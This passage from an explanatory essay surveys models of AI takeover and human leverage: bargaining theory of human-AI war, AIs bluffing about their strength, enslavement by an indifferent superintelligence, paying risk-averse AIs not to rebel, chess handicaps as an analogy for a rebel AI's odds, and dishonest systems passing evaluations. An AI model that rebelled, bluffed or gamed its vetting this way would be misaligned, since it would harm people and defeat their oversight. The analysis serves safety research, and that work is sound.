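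The model also assumes that people are worth more to the superintelligence alive and working than the resources they use up. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage: even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might produce zinc faster than people but have more valuable things to do. But comparative advantage does not protect a worker who produces less than the resources that keep her alive could produce in another use. If someone mines $50 worth of zinc a day, and the land and energy that support her could supply $80 worth of computing, a ruler indifferent to her welfare would prefer the computing. A patient ruler would then be worse for her, because it would have more reason to invest in machines that replace her.

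In every case after the first, people have already lost control and cannot punish the superintelligence. In the third case, Thompson describes them as having no choices. He considers the possibility that it would enslave them, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. His model therefore describes how people would fare after losing control, and gives little reason to think they would keep it.

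### Fighting or bargaining

People might resist before they become so weak. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) considers AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, with conflicting goals. He uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer, and the model has to explain why wars happen at all.

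Suppose the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, the winner gets everything in dispute, and each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the value of what is in dispute. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to people. Both sides prefer a peaceful split if it gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 of the total. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

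The sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 0.9, it will demand at least 0.8. If people think the AI's chance is 0.6, they will offer at most 0.7. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. Greater intelligence might not help, since each side can gain by bluffing about its strength. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise attributes bargaining failures in general to incentives, not to a lack of ability.

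War can also break out when both sides know all the facts, if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95, and the division will take place after that. The AI will then demand at least 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, leaving people with at most 0.15. They can expect 0.2 from fighting now, so they do better to fight. The AI would like to promise them more, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise.

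More generally, let p be the AI's present chance of winning, Δ the coming increase, and a and h the costs of war to the AI and to people. People do better by fighting now if:

1 − p − h > 1 − (p + Δ − a), which simplifies to Δ > a + h

A shift in power larger than the two sides' combined losses from war therefore leaves no deal that people can rely on. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.85, people could still get as much as 0.25 by waiting. A larger shift need not lead to war if the AI can hand over something valuable in advance that it could never take back, but this is hard for a party about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises a similar problem for a country that gains a decisive advantage from AI, since whatever the country gives up to back a promise may look small beside what it could gain by breaking it.

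Goldstein adds that wars are harder to limit when the two sides have little in common. Countries can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI might have no cities for people to spare. He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions. Slower growth would keep each shift in power small, which might prevent a war but would not stop people's bargaining position from getting worse.

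Goldstein says the model doesn't apply to AI systems dramatically stronger than people, for whom fighting us would do about as much harm as stepping on an anthill does to us. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.99 and its loss from fighting were 0.001 of what was in dispute, it would demand at least 0.989 of the total. There would still be a peaceful deal, but people would get about 1%.

### Peace that leaves people worse off

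A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for people that may be less than they had before AI existed. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out when an AI that doesn't care about people would still agree to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive, so that people need only a quarter of all resources to have what they had before. Suppose also that this quarter is enough for them to keep supplying the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on. With the other three quarters, the AI can produce 75% of what it could with all resources and people's full support. If it could produce only 60% by taking everything and working without people, it gains by leaving them their quarter. If it could produce 80%, it does better alone, and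 people need another source of leverage.

People might threaten to do damage. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't need people at all will leave them a quarter of what it could produce only if they could otherwise destroy more than that. Destroying such a large share becomes harder as the AI grows. Damage worth 100 is half the output of a system that produces 200, but only 1% of the output of one that produces 10,000.

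Mohseni explicitly assumes that AI will come to depend less on people. But the dependence could last if new kinds of work for people keep appearing. Mohseni also cites the objection that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This is reassuring only if the AI has no use for the land they occupy or the energy they use.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes changing which gambles an AI will take. Suppose an AI cares only about the expected amount of resources it controls and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it would probably not believe them.

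Developers could instead try to train systems for which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Forethought suggests aiming for this utility function, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Utility can never exceed 1 on this scale, so even the whole universe is worth barely more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose that a failed rebellion would leave the AI with nothing, and that it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day.

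Such a deal can still work if the AI becomes more powerful. If its chance of a successful takeover rose to 80% and it were 90% sure of being paid, about $220 would be enough. But if it were 95% sure of success and still 90% sure of being paid, no payment would be enough, because cooperating could be worth at most 0.9. Forethought accepts that the method fails for extremely powerful systems and hopes that people can make deals with weaker ones first, for instance by paying them to reveal that they have the wrong goals or to help with safety research.

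An AI that is too risk-averse, on the other hand, might steal $10 that it was sure to get away with instead of waiting for a larger but less certain wage. But the acceptable range of risk aversion is wide. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for a superintelligence's work.

This proposal tests Argument A with an AI that is coherent, maximises expected utility and may have goals that conflict with ours, yet prefers a small wage to an even chance of ruling the universe. The argument therefore holds only if AI systems value very large gains enough to gamble for them. It is uncertain whether training can reliably prevent this. Forethought is cautiously optimistic, partly because developers can easily check whether a system chose the safer option. But competition could work against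 developers. In Mohseni's model, if AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while people reliably penalise misaligned variants, and the same may be true of risk aversion.

### How far skill makes up for a bad start

An AI system that rebelled would probably start with far fewer resources than people have. Its chance of winning would depend on how much superior skill can make up for this, and chess engines give a rough idea. The engine Komodo would have easily beaten the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura or the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon in an even game. In 2016 it gave Nakamura small advantages, such as an extra pawn or several free moves, and still won their four-game match by 2½ to 1½. In 2020 it played Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1, because its skill did not make up for this larger disadvantage.

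An ordinary chess engine plans as if its opponent will find the best replies, which is a poor way to play from a losing position against a weaker player. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained to play with missing pieces have since beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. So the amount of material that skill can replace depends partly on whether the stronger player has learned to make things difficult for a weaker one. There is still a limit to the handicap that skill can overcome. In Go, KataGo lost to Shin Jin-seo after giving him a two-stone start.

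Chess differs from a contest between an AI and its operators in ways that could favour either side. A chess engine can't copy itself, recruit its opponent's pieces or persuade its opponent that no game is taking place. It also has to wait its turn, whereas an AI could act thousands of times before its operators responded. But a grandmaster can't switch off the engine mid-game or ask a second engine for advice, and operators may be able to do both. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information, so looking further ahead nearly always helps. In war or business, much depends on facts that nobody can work out by reasoning alone, so extra skill may help less.

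### Handing over decisions

Operators may give an AI system more power every year because it performs well, whereas a chess engine gets no extra pieces for playing well. Grace and colleagues set out an argument in which AI systems gain control mainly because they are better at making decisions. People will assign most decisions to them wherever competence matters, and the systems will be able to manoeuvre their way into others. If AI systems make most decisions, the argument continues, people will no longer control the future, which will then go badly by human standards. The systems need not have better judgement than people, since being cheaper or faster might be enough.

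Competition could make this hard to resist. Suppose the wholesaler and its rivals all keep 3% of their revenue as profit, and that purchasing systems cut costs by an amount equal to 4% of revenue. Once the rivals pass these savings on to customers, a firm that still relies on human buyers will lose money. Its managers may see the danger in depending on the system but be unable to afford human buyers. The firm could become dependent in this way even if the system never exploits an inconsistency, wins a war or wants anything from them.

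People also have trouble choosing a trustworthy system when it knows more than they do. Grace and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares us to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews and references may not help the child much, because a dishonest candidate can prepare for them too.

Grace and colleagues' main counterargument is that people already use software that far outperforms them at many tasks and don't seem to lose power as a result. A navigation app chooses nearly every turn, but the driver still chooses the destination and can ignore the app. This seems right about most present software, and it shows that the number of decisions a system makes is a poor measure of its control, and that it matters more whether people can take those decisions back.

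A driver who has followed the app for years may no longer know the way, but she can buy a map. The wholesaler's managers may have nothing to fall back on once their own buyers have left and the suppliers deal only with other machines. By turning the system off for a week every year and doing the buying themselves, they could find out whether they can still manage without it before it was too late.
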